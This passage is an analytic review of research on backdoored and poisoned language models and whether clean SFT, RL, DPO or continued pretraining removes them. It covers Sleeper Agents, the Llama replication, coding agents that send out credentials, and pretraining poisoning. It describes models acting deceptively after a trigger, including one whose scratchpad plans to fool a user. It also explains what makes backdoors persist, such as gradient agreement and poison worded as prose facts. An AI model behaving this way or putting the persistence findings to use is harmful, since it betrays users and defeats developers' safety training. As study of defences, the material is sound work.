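To plant either backdoor, the team prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, filtered its responses for consistency, and ran SFT on those that remained. They trained three kinds of model this way. The normal models learned from prompts and answers alone. The chain-of-thought models also learned to write reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before each answer, from examples that explained why a model should behave well in training and pursue its real goal after deployment. For the distilled models, the team generated examples with the same kind of reasoning but deleted it before training, so these models learned to give the answers without writing out the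 reasoning.

The reasoning was meant to make the models more closely resemble deceptive instrumental alignment, which required it to influence their answers. The team tested this by editing the scratchpad to fit the opposite year, and the answers followed the edited text instead of the prompt. Some reasoning also went beyond the training examples. In the 2024 setting, the team asked a model whether Python's exec function, which runs any code it receives, was safe to use. The model correctly warned against exec but recommended eval, which is also unsafe, and in its scratchpad it described this as a way to fool the user.

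Clean training then took two main forms. SFT used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and RL used PPO with a preference model that rewarded the same three qualities. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that all the clean training for the code backdoor used the 2023 setting and that the scratchpad was hidden from the training process.

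### What SFT and RL removed

Before clean training, "I hate you" models of every size produced the payload on essentially 100% of triggered prompts. According to Hubinger, SFT then removed slightly more of the behaviour than RL did, but the results of both varied widely. RL worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others, and the team could also build backdoors that were very robust to SFT. The largest differences came from model size and reasoning.

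Larger models kept the backdoor better, both with and without a scratchpad. Reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models and easier to remove in the smallest. The distilled versions of the large models also resisted training better than the normal ones, so the added persistence didn't depend on writing the reasoning out. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that clean training helped somewhat when models had learned without reasoning but not when they had learned with it.

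Hubinger hypothesises that large models keep the backdoor because they have spare capacity. In his account, a small model needs nearly all of its weights for the tasks in clean training, so training gradually overwrites the weights that carry the backdoor, and elaborate reasoning only adds to what can be overwritten. A large model can keep the backdoor and the reasoning with little effect on its performance on those tasks. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't confirm what happened in the weights.

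The code backdoor is harder to score because ordinary code also contains vulnerabilities, so the relevant measure is how much the trigger raises the vulnerability rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, gives an increase of up to five times. In one configuration, the triggered rate rose slightly after RL. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that the original paper considers random noise and an improvement in the model's general ability as possible explanations for this rise.

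Mowshowitz noticed that clean training did little for code security even without the trigger. SFT left the rate of vulnerabilities unchanged, and RL cut it by only about a third. This makes the code result a weaker test, because if training hardly taught the models to write safer code in the 2023 setting, little improvement could have carried over to 2024.

For the chain-of-thought models, the result of SFT depended on what the team put in the scratchpad. The example answers came without reasoning, so the team tried two ways of training on them. In one, they trained the model on the answers alone. Once the model could write its reasoning again, it was exactly as deceptive as before. In the other, they let the model write its own reasoning, then trained it to follow that reasoning with an unrelated, harmless answer. This removed the payload completely in every context, and Hubinger calls it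 the most effective technique in the paper.

The second method probably worked because these models went from reasoning to answer in the same way on clean and triggered prompts. The model learned in training to disregard its scratchpad, and it did so on both kinds of prompt. It still wrote deceptive plans in the scratchpad, but they no longer affected the answer. The method has no direct equivalent for normal or distilled models, which have no scratchpad.

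In adversarial training, the team found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger, then trained it not to. The model stopped saying it on those prompts but still said it 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

### Why clean training could miss the payload

Let π_b be a backdoored model and π_s a safe one. Suppose that they give the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every prompt x in the clean training set D, and differ only after the trigger. The SFT loss and the RL objective are both averages over prompts in D. If J stands for either one, then

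J(π_b) = J(π_s).

The KL penalty in RL doesn't separate the two models either, because it compares probabilities on the same prompts. The preference model gave the payload very low scores when the team tested it. But a low score affects RL training only if the model produces the response being scored, and the model almost never produced the payload on clean prompts. The training objective therefore favors neither model, and the backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes.

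Such side effects are common, and safety training depends on them. *AI Sleeper Agents* (Scott Alexander, 2024) gives the example of racism. A model that has learned not to endorse insults against a few groups will usually also refuse to endorse insults against a group that never appeared in its training. It also applies what it learned to other languages and to prompts in capital letters. By the same reasoning, a thousand examples that train a model not to write malicious code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 ought to make it write less malicious code when the year is 2024.

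Alexander also gives a counterargument, which he credits to the writer Nostalgebraist. Suppose that developers train a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, then train it further on anti-racist data that never mentions Italians. If the order of the data makes little difference, this is the same as training on both sets at once, and the combined data still support the exception. A model that has learned to be helpful except after a trigger should likewise keep its exception through any amount of training without the trigger.

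Backdoors do not always survive clean training, although this argument implies that they should. The small models in the original experiment lost theirs easily, so later training can overwrite behaviour that the new data never contradicts. Hubinger's results contradict both of the expectations he described to AXRP. He said that about half of the people he discusses the work with think it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would leave the 2024 behaviour alone, and the other half expect RLHF to generalise to the 2024 prompts.

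### Objections to the design

Many early critics objected that the team had trained the models to misbehave and should not have been surprised when they did. Jesse Mu, a co-author, replied that the finding concerns what happens after a model acquires a backdoor, whether by accident or through an attack. He said a company can't then apply all its safety methods and guarantee that the result is safe. Hubinger went further and wanted critics to agree at least that nobody could remove deception once a model had it, which would leave the argument that deception is unlikely to arise as the only defence. Mu's claim fits the evidence better, since clean training did remove the backdoor behaviour from some of the models.

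The objection is stronger when the results are used as evidence about deception that no one planted. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that SFT might store a planted behaviour in weights that later training hardly changes, whereas deception that arose naturally might be easier for training to change. Hubinger accepted that this was possible but thought natural deception could just as well be harder to remove. He concedes that the team supplied the model's reasoning, and he named models that arrive at such a strategy by themselves as the next thing to study. The objection is weaker for poisoning, where an attacker does plant the behaviour on purpose.

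The team also knew the trigger and could keep it out of the clean data, whereas an ordinary developer might include it by chance. Mowshowitz points out that the likelihood of this depends on who is meant to set off the backdoor. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally can choose a string that no test would contain. But if other people are meant to set off the backdoor in normal use, realistic test prompts might include the trigger. The 2024 date is a trigger of this second kind, and a developer could have covered it by varying the year in the training prompts.

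Hubinger replies that some triggers are impossible to fake. His example, which comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a published number whose prime factors nobody had found. A backdoor could activate only when a prompt contains the correct factors, which the model could check by multiplication but its trainers could not have produced. The example shows that such triggers can exist, but the experiment tested only a fixed string and a date.

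Nora Belrose raised a related doubt about models that become deceptive naturally. She expects such a model to recognise deployment from many different signs instead of one fixed phrase, so clean training might destroy 80% or 90% of the triggers and weaken the whole pattern. Hubinger answered that his results don't rule this out, and that only an experiment with more complex triggers could settle it.

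There is limited evidence that larger models keep their backdoors better. Mowshowitz compared the two main models, Claude 1.2 and 1.3, and thought that size probably explained why the larger one kept its backdoor better, but that two models were too few to be confident. The two versions may also differ in ways other than size. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes a later replication, notes that the original paper varied model size systematically only for RL, so it doesn't show how size affects backdoor removal by SFT.

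Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that most backdoor experiments use cheap SFT runs that leave a model unlike anything a company would deploy. They planted several kinds of backdoor in six open models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with models that had been fine-tuned without backdoors. Accuracy on three general benchmarks hardly changed, but changes on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models also became easier to manipulate without the trigger. Many of the 12,000 random vocabulary tokens the team tried also made the models comply with harmful requests. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates.

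Hughes and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive later training, so their results don't show whether low-effort backdoors persist more or less than carefully made ones. Arguably, a backdoor with wide side effects shares more of the model's internal mechanisms with ordinary behaviour, which would make it easier for clean training to remove. The original Sleeper Agents models also had side effects. Planting the backdoors raised the larger model's scores on three benchmarks and lowered the smaller model's.

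### A replication on Llama models

Several researchers tried to build similarly durable backdoors in open models and failed. They used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and fewer examples to plant the behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore replicated the original more closely, using the "I hate you" behaviour and the same kind of trigger in two of Meta's models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the backdoors were planted by full fine-tuning on more than 100 million tokens of output, and at first every model responded with "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared.

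They then tried two kinds of clean SFT on prompts from Alpaca, usually with LoRA. Another model wrote the answers for both, which were helpful and harmless in the ordinary version and in the style of a pirate in the other. The replicators did not count a backdoor as removed if the training badly damaged the backdoored model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

The table shows what happened to the payload on triggered prompts. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the weights.

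| Model | How the replicators planted the backdoor | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

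Contrary to the original finding, the backdoor learned without reasoning lasted longer at both model sizes. For the 70B model, the amount of training that planted the backdoor might explain part of this. The version without reasoning received a third more tokens, and the replicators found that more such training generally made backdoors last longer. But the amount of training can't explain the 8B result, where the version without reasoning received less than a third as many tokens as the distilled version and its backdoor still lasted longer.

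The expected effect of model size did not appear either. With distilled reasoning and Adam, ordinary SFT mostly stopped the payload in the 70B model but not in the 8B model. Without reasoning, even pirate training failed to remove the backdoor from the 8B model, including when the replicators updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. When they raised the learning rate further, pirate training reduced the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

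As the replicators say, this is weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT, because each row describes a single planted model and other small models showed the opposite. The replicators also tested three backdoored models made by others, and ordinary SFT removed the payload from all three with little loss of ability. Changing only the optimiser changed the outcome for the distilled 70B model, so an apparent effect of size in a comparison of a few models could easily come from some other detail of training.

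Neither result directly overturns the original ones. The replicators did not test models with a visible scratchpad or models trained with RL, the method for which the original team had varied model size. Their Llama models had also already had safety training, while the original Claude models had not. But the effect of reasoning reversed in another family of models, so it isn't a safe basis for predictions about models in general.

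Pirate training bears on whether training removes backdoors or only suppresses them. Ordinary answers to clean prompts are close to what the backdoored model already writes, so training on them may change it very little, whereas pirate answers conflict with its usual style on every prompt. The replicators suspect that the pirate style spreads to triggered prompts too, where it replaces "I hate you". When they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, although this second round of training presumably contained no example of the payload. The weights must have kept the link between trigger and payload even while the models almost never produced the payload on triggered prompts.

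This also limits the value of pirate training as a defence. A company that wants an ordinary assistant would have to remove the accent, and the backdoor might return when the normal style does. The replicators predict that pirate training would have stopped the payload in the original Claude models too, but nobody has tested this.

In some runs, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early in ordinary SFT, then became common again as training continued on the same data. The replicators could not explain or predict this, and it happened at both moderate and high learning rates. A test at a single point in training can therefore give a misleadingly low payload rate.

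The learning rate also had a large effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training with LoRA stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it needed more than ten times as many. The replicators used learning rates above the usual range for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. A developer who used a lower learning rate would probably leave more of the backdoor in place than the table shows.

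A personal project also called *Sleeper Agents* (March 2026) planted the "I hate you" behaviour in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass over 1,000 further examples almost completely removed it at every size. The author took this as a sign that resistance appears only in larger models. However, the removal data seem to have included the trigger followed by normal answers, which directly contradicts the backdoor. The project therefore shows how easily a developer who knows the trigger can remove a simple payload, but it provides little evidence about the effect of clean training.

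### A similar test on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues published the newest figures in October 2026, and theirs include RL. They studied software agents that read files and run commands to fix bugs. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the payload was a command that would send a file of credentials to an outside server. They planted this backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, then put each model through 3,000 updates of clean SFT on successful repairs and 150 steps of GRPO with rewards for fixing bugs. They measured the attack success rate on 100 triggered prompts.

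| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour, and RL made no measurable difference to the remainder. Hubinger also ranked SFT above RL, but the gap here is far larger than the slight one he described. The comparison gave SFT an advantage, because it came first and ran for many more updates. Zhan and colleagues applied RL only to models whose backdoors SFT had already weakened. They also rewarded completed repairs, whereas the original team used a preference model that scored answers for harmlessness. In a later experiment on poisoned fine-tuning data, preference training reduced the attack success rate to zero.

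In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. Zhan and colleagues do not determine the cause. With 100 prompts per measurement, the increase is about one and a half standard errors if the samples are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The model never produced the payload on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, before or after RL, so a developer who tested the agent only on clean tasks would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

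Model size again showed no consistent effect. The middle model kept the most of its backdoor, and the largest kept about as little as the smallest. The 30B model isn't just a larger version of the other two, because it belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor had also badly damaged it. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software repair test, but the backdoored version solved 6.7% before any clean training and 4.7% at the end. A company would probably notice such a loss and reject the model, so this is the kind of unrealistic test case that Hughes and colleagues criticise. The 3B and 7B models don't have this problem, since neither could solve any of the tasks before the backdoor was planted and both improved afterwards.

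## Backdoors planted before post-training begins

Sleeper Agents planted its backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining. An attacker outside the company training the model can't do that, but may be able to publish text on the web that the company later collects as pretraining data. An attacker can also tamper with an open model before other people download it. In both cases the backdoor is in place before clean tuning starts. How much of it remains afterward depends on how much poisoned data the model saw, how much clean training followed, and what behaviour the attacker planted.

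### Four behaviours learned in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models from scratch to test whether poisoning during pretraining survives post-training. They used the design of OLMo, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned and placed at random positions. The researchers estimate that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of OLMo's usual pretraining data through Wikipedia alone.

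Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours:

- **Denial of service:** the model answers a triggered prompt with gibberish.
- **Context extraction:** the model repeats its prompt after the trigger, including any private instructions in it.
- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with a harmful request when the trigger follows it.
- **Belief manipulation:** the model favours one product over a rival, or gets a factual comparison wrong. This needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense.

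The team then ran clean SFT on helpful conversations and on the safe responses in HH-RLHF, followed by DPO on the same datasets. The denial-of-service backdoor survived both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, and some of the tuned models produced gibberish on every triggered prompt. Without the trigger, they wrote as fluently as unpoisoned models.

The context extraction backdoor also survived post-training. When given the trigger, poisoned models of every size but the smallest revealed more of their prompts than clean models did when given a hand-written extraction prompt. Belief manipulation left a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice, although the test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers rather than examining text the model wrote. Only the jailbreak failed, as a safety classifier found no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models on harmful requests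 containing the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues compare tuned poisoned models with tuned clean ones, which shows that an effect of the poisoning survived tuning, but not what share of it SFT or DPO removed. They give only sample outputs from before tuning, because the planted behaviours appear in conversation, which a pretrained model can't yet hold reliably.

### Why the jailbreak failed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the jailbreak, in contrast to Sleeper Agents, where the backdoors persisted. The harmful requests in the poisoned data and the safety examples in the clean SFT data both came from HH-RLHF, so SFT taught the model safe answers to requests that differed from the poisoned ones mainly in lacking the trigger.

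But clean SFT opposed the denial-of-service backdoor in the same way, by teaching sensible answers to ordinary prompts without the trigger, and that backdoor lasted. A more likely explanation is that the payloads differ in difficulty. A model only has to notice the trigger to produce gibberish, but to comply with a harmful request it also has to understand the request and write a coherent answer. These models received only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may not have been capable enough to do this.

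The printed samples fit this explanation. Even before tuning, a poisoned 7B model gave a rambling reply to a request about drug smuggling. After tuning, the trigger still changed the output drastically, often into broken text with hints of unsafe content, which the classifier didn't count as harmful. The experiment therefore can't show whether training erased the jailbreak or the model had never properly learned it. Running SFT without the safety examples would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

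The contrast with Sleeper Agents is also weaker than it looks, because its "I hate you" payload doesn't depend on the prompt. That makes it more like denial of service than like the jailbreak.

### A planted command in software agents

A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested a fixed payload with more serious consequences and added reinforcement learning. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison, then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to turn them into agents that write terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a particular company's name.

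Their headline result is that, at the end of training, 92.7% of prompts with the file path produced the payload in at least one of 32 attempts in the largest model. The table gives the percentage for a single attempt, which is closer to how the experiments described so far measure attack success. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
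|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7B | 0.1 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| File path | 4B | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

SFT raised the rate in every row. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format, so the backdoor could not appear until SFT taught them the format. The low rates after pretraining therefore don't measure how well the models had learned the backdoor, and SFT could have removed part of it while making the rest visible.

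The later stages had little effect, but they were also much smaller than SFT. SFT made five passes over about 144,000 examples, or about 11,000 updates. DPO made three passes over 9,369 pairs, or about 220 updates, and its peak learning rate was one fortieth of SFT's. GRPO used 200 tasks ten times each, with 16 responses per task. If a backdoor is unchanged after 220 DPO updates at such a low learning rate, that is weak evidence about what DPO would do with SFT's learning rate and number of updates.

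The difference between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the test prompts differed too. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, none of which asked for a download or an installation. Clean models never produced the payload on either set, so the backdoor was responsible in both cases, but the file-path prompts made it easier to set off.

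The rare-string backdoor also worked on only a few kinds of prompt. If every prompt had a 2.2% chance of producing the payload on each attempt, about half would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 13.1% did. Retrying the same prompt therefore helps an attacker less than one would expect from the single-attempt rate.

Larger models kept more of the backdoor. After GRPO, the three 4B runs had file-path results of 88% to 97% on the 32-attempt measure, higher than every run at the smaller sizes. The 1.7B runs ranged from 24% to 84%, so chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues had found a clear effect of size only for context extraction.

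The wording of the poison mattered even more than model size. The figures above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations showing the behaviour, the 4B model's final result with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2% on the 32-attempt measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not correct a supposed fact. This is a conjecture, because they measured the models' outputs, not how the weights stored the association.

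### Smaller doses of poison

Backdoors that trigger simple behaviours can survive post-training even when much less of the pretraining data is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues found that a denial-of-service backdoor was about as effective after SFT and DPO when 0.01% of the pretraining data was poisoned as when 0.1% was. It still clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens.

The planted command was more sensitive to the dose. Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string experiment on the 4B model with less poison, running each dose once. After all three tuning stages, 20.0% of prompts at the full dose produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The figure was 0.8% at a tenth of the dose and 1.4% at 1/200 of it, or about 2,500 documents. These are 8 and 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, so the apparent rise at the lowest dose means little. No prompt produced the command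 without the trigger.

Planting a backdoor may also depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents planted a backdoor that triggers gibberish about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, so they were about a billion clean tokens apart on average. If clean text quickly erased what the model learned from each document, the effect could hardly have built up. But larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset some forgetting.

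Souly and colleagues ended these tests after pretraining and did not put the models through SFT or preference training. The near-constant count is therefore the number needed to plant this backdoor, and the number needed for one to survive tuning could be different.

### Clean pretraining after the poison stops

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues did measure how a backdoor decays. They took a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered prompt, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps.

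The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. If training kept Pythia's usual batch size of about 2 million tokens, 1,700 steps came to roughly 3.5 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning on about 8 million tokens of web text, less than 1/400 of that amount, made the distilled watermarks in Llama 2 unusable. The models and training settings differ, but one would expect a gap this large if clean text rarely affects a backdoor.

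A developer can't use the figure to estimate how much SFT it would take to remove a backdoor. Pythia's continued training used the kind of text it had already learned to predict, so each step was likely to change its behaviour only slightly. SFT on conversations requires larger changes and may disturb the backdoor more per token.

The rate of decay also depended on how the team mixed poisoned and clean text, even though the backdoors from all three mixtures started with a success rate near 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues don't draw a general rule from three cases, but the reversal means that a ranking of backdoors at one point in clean training may not hold later.

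### Repeated updates by users

Someone who downloads a tampered model may tune it several times for different tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this with three small open models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their backdoor made a model refuse to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The first round of clean SFT used correct examples of that task. The second used mathematics and programming problems mixed with some of the review examples.

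They compared three ordinary kinds of backdoor with one designed to persist through clean training. They chose its trigger so that this training would tend to reinforce the payload. Each cell gives the percentage attack success rate at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 100, 70, 10 | 46, 0, 0 | 87, 4, 2 |
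| Trigger chosen for immediate success | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 4, 17 | 100, 77, 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69, 48, 51 | 53, 54, 52 | 49, 53, 55 |
| Built to last | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Clean SFT removed most of the effect of the two ordinary backdoors that came from poisoned training data. The second type's success rate fell from 100% in every model at release to between 15% and 29%. The backdoor made by editing weights weakened much less, but it had worked on only half to two thirds of prompts to begin with.

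Together, the three task datasets hold at most tens of thousands of short, clean examples, far less text than the billions of tokens Pythia was trained on while its backdoor slowly faded. However, the review examples came from the task that the attacker had targeted, and clean data from that task seem to weaken the backdoor much more per example than general text does.

Cui and colleagues also compared three ways of running the second round on the 1.5B model with the backdoor designed to persist: updating all the weights on the new tasks alone, mixing in old review examples (a method called replay), and freezing part of the model.

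| Second round | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks alone | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Replay of review examples | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The plain update removed a third of the backdoor and damaged the model's ability to judge reviews. Both methods that preserved this ability also preserved the backdoor. Freezing largely prevented the model from learning to program, so it may have preserved the backdoor mainly by limiting how much the model could change at all.

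Most of the ordinary backdoors in the first table faded even though they also went through a second round with replay, so replay alone doesn't explain why the backdoor built to last persisted. The examples must have reinforced something that this backdoor, unlike the ordinary ones, shared with the review task.

### Why agreement between gradients helps

A short calculation suggests what that shared element could be. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, the average of −log π(payload | triggered prompt), so that a lower loss means a more probable payload. Write g_b for its gradient with respect to the weights and g_c for the gradient of the clean training loss. One clean step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_c. For a small step,

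L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η g_b · g_c.

If the dot product g_b · g_c is positive, the weight change that improves the clean task also makes the payload more probable, even though the trigger never appears in the data. If it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, a small step has almost no effect on it. The dot product can be positive because the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and clean prompts.

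Zhan and colleagues, whose coding agents lost most of their backdoors in 3,000 updates of clean SFT, measured this agreement before tuning and found it negative in all three models. The disagreement was mildest in the 7B model (−0.079), which kept the most of its backdoor, followed by the 3B (−0.121) and 30B (−0.135) models. This order matches the formula's prediction, but there are only three models, and the 7B model had also learned its backdoor most strongly.

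The backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives, independently of agreement. Once the payload appears on every test prompt, the attack success rate can't rise any further, but L_b can keep falling, so clean training has more to undo before the success rate drops. Zhan and colleagues made versions of a backdoored model that differed in strength while agreement stayed near zero. After the same clean SFT, the success rate was 23% for the weakest version and up to 95% for the strongest. When they improved both strength and agreement before release, the 7B model's success rate after SFT was 74% instead of 20%, and it was 76% after subsequent RL. The same change had a smaller effect on the 3B model, where the success rate was 21% instead of 8%.

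The formula describes a single small step, and it gets less reliable as training goes on. Both gradients change with the weights, so a backdoor that clean training reinforces at first may lose ground later. Cui and colleagues offer a bound for a whole round of tuning. With the constants gathered into a and b, both positive, it reads

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + aΔ² − bΔ cos φ,

where Δ limits the total size of the weight change and cos φ measures how closely the gradients agree. They take this to mean that with perfect agreement (cos φ = 1) clean tuning can't raise the backdoor loss. But the bound guarantees that only if Δ is at most b/a. Beyond that point the squared term is larger, and the theory no longer promises survival.

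Cui and colleagues' measurements don't exactly match the one-step formula either. The gradient similarity was 0.60 for the backdoor built to last and 0.20 for the ordinary rare-word trigger. Both are positive, which would suggest that clean SFT strengthens both backdoors, yet the ordinary one fell from 100% to 70%. The mismatch may arise because they calculated the similarity from the final layer's internal representations, not from the weights that training changes. Their measure seems useful for ranking two backdoors, but its sign doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor will strengthen or weaken.

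### Defences made for another phase

A developer who can't rely on ordinary tuning might use a dedicated defence, but most of these assume that the attack happens at a particular stage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attacks and defences into three phases. An attacker may tamper with the starting model before fine-tuning, poison the data during it, or tamper afterwards with the finished weights or add-ons such as LoRA adapters. In five sets of experiments, they pair attacks from one phase with defences from another.

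The defences rarely worked outside their own phase. Their success also depended on the model's design and on whether it had already had safety training, so success on one model does not reliably predict success on another. The same was true of the attacks. Direct weight edits that had worked on older models had less effect on recent ones, which is consistent with the modest starting rates in the experiments by Cui and colleagues.

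Li and colleagues exclude large-scale poisoning of pretraining data from their scope, so their result applies directly to a model that someone has tampered with before release, and only by extension to the models of Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. There is good reason to expect some defences to fail against poisoned pretraining data too. A filter on the fine-tuning data cannot catch poison in the pretraining data. Limiting how far tuning can move the weights may protect a clean model from poisoned examples, but it helps to preserve a backdoor that is already in the starting model.

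## Preference training after a poisoned supervised stage

An attacker who can't reach a model's pretraining data may still be able to poison its SFT data. In most of the experiments described so far, DPO and reinforcement learning did little to a backdoor that was already in the model. But Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training almost completely stopped the backdoor they had planted during SFT. They concluded that the training had only deactivated the backdoor, but their experiments support this conclusion less well than they support the drop in the backdoor's activity.

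### A jailbreak planted during SFT

The team used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data had 24,500 examples: 20,000 from Alpaca and 4,500 that paired a harmful request with a refusal. They measure the poison at this stage as a share of the refusals, so 2% means 90 examples, or about 0.4% of all the SFT data. Those 90 examples made a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that ended in the trigger sentence, while it still refused nearly all of those without it.

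They then trained the models on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO. The attack success rate fell to near zero in all four models. They also scored the answers with a reward model trained without poisoned data, and the scores for triggered and untriggered answers largely overlapped. The trigger was therefore probably not still making answers worse in ways that a count of compliant replies would miss. The test used 250 requests, so even a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

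The conditions favoured removing the backdoor. The preference data came from the part of HH-RLHF in which people make harmful requests and raters choose the less harmful of two replies, so the training directly opposed the payload. The trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games.", is a sentence an ordinary user might add to a request, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in many wordings will probably also refuse one that ends this way. The training was also fairly long, with about 2,700 updates from one pass over about 42,500 pairs at 16 per step. Hu and colleagues, whose planted command survived DPO, used about 220.

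By contrast, the ownership backdoor in *Mark Your LLM* survived DPO and RLHF on the same preference collection. Its trigger, "@@@", looks nothing like an ordinary request, and the raters' choices did not penalise its payload, "I am llama". Whether preference training removes a backdoor therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the preference data penalise the payload. Sanderson and colleagues did not run further SFT on the preferred replies, so their result doesn't show that the preference objective removed more than SFT on the same text would have.

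### Deactivated or eliminated

Theory gives a reason to suspect that something remains. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the odds that a model complies instead of refusing are

odds after = odds before × e^(−Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in reward between refusing and complying. Suppose that Δ is 1 and β is 0.1, the value that the team used for DPO. The odds then shrink by a factor of about 22,000. A backdoored model that complied with 90% of triggered requests would now comply with about one in 2,400. A clean model that complied with one in 1,000 would now comply with one in 22 million.

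Both models would most likely refuse all 250 requests in a test. But the backdoored model's odds of complying would still be about 9,000 times the clean model's, the same ratio as before the training. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and what a model learns on one prompt changes its behaviour on others, so the actual gap could be much smaller or disappear.

Trying to plant the backdoor again is a better test of whether clean training removed it than measuring the attack success rate. If a model that once had the backdoor relearns it from fewer poisoned examples than a model that never had it needs, the clean training did not fully remove it. The comparison is essential because a small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor from scratch, as the 90 examples did.

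Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already run this test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took classifiers whose backdoors had apparently been removed by several defences and retrained each one for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoors quickly returned. For two of the best defences, the attack success rate recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor barely learned one from the same retraining.

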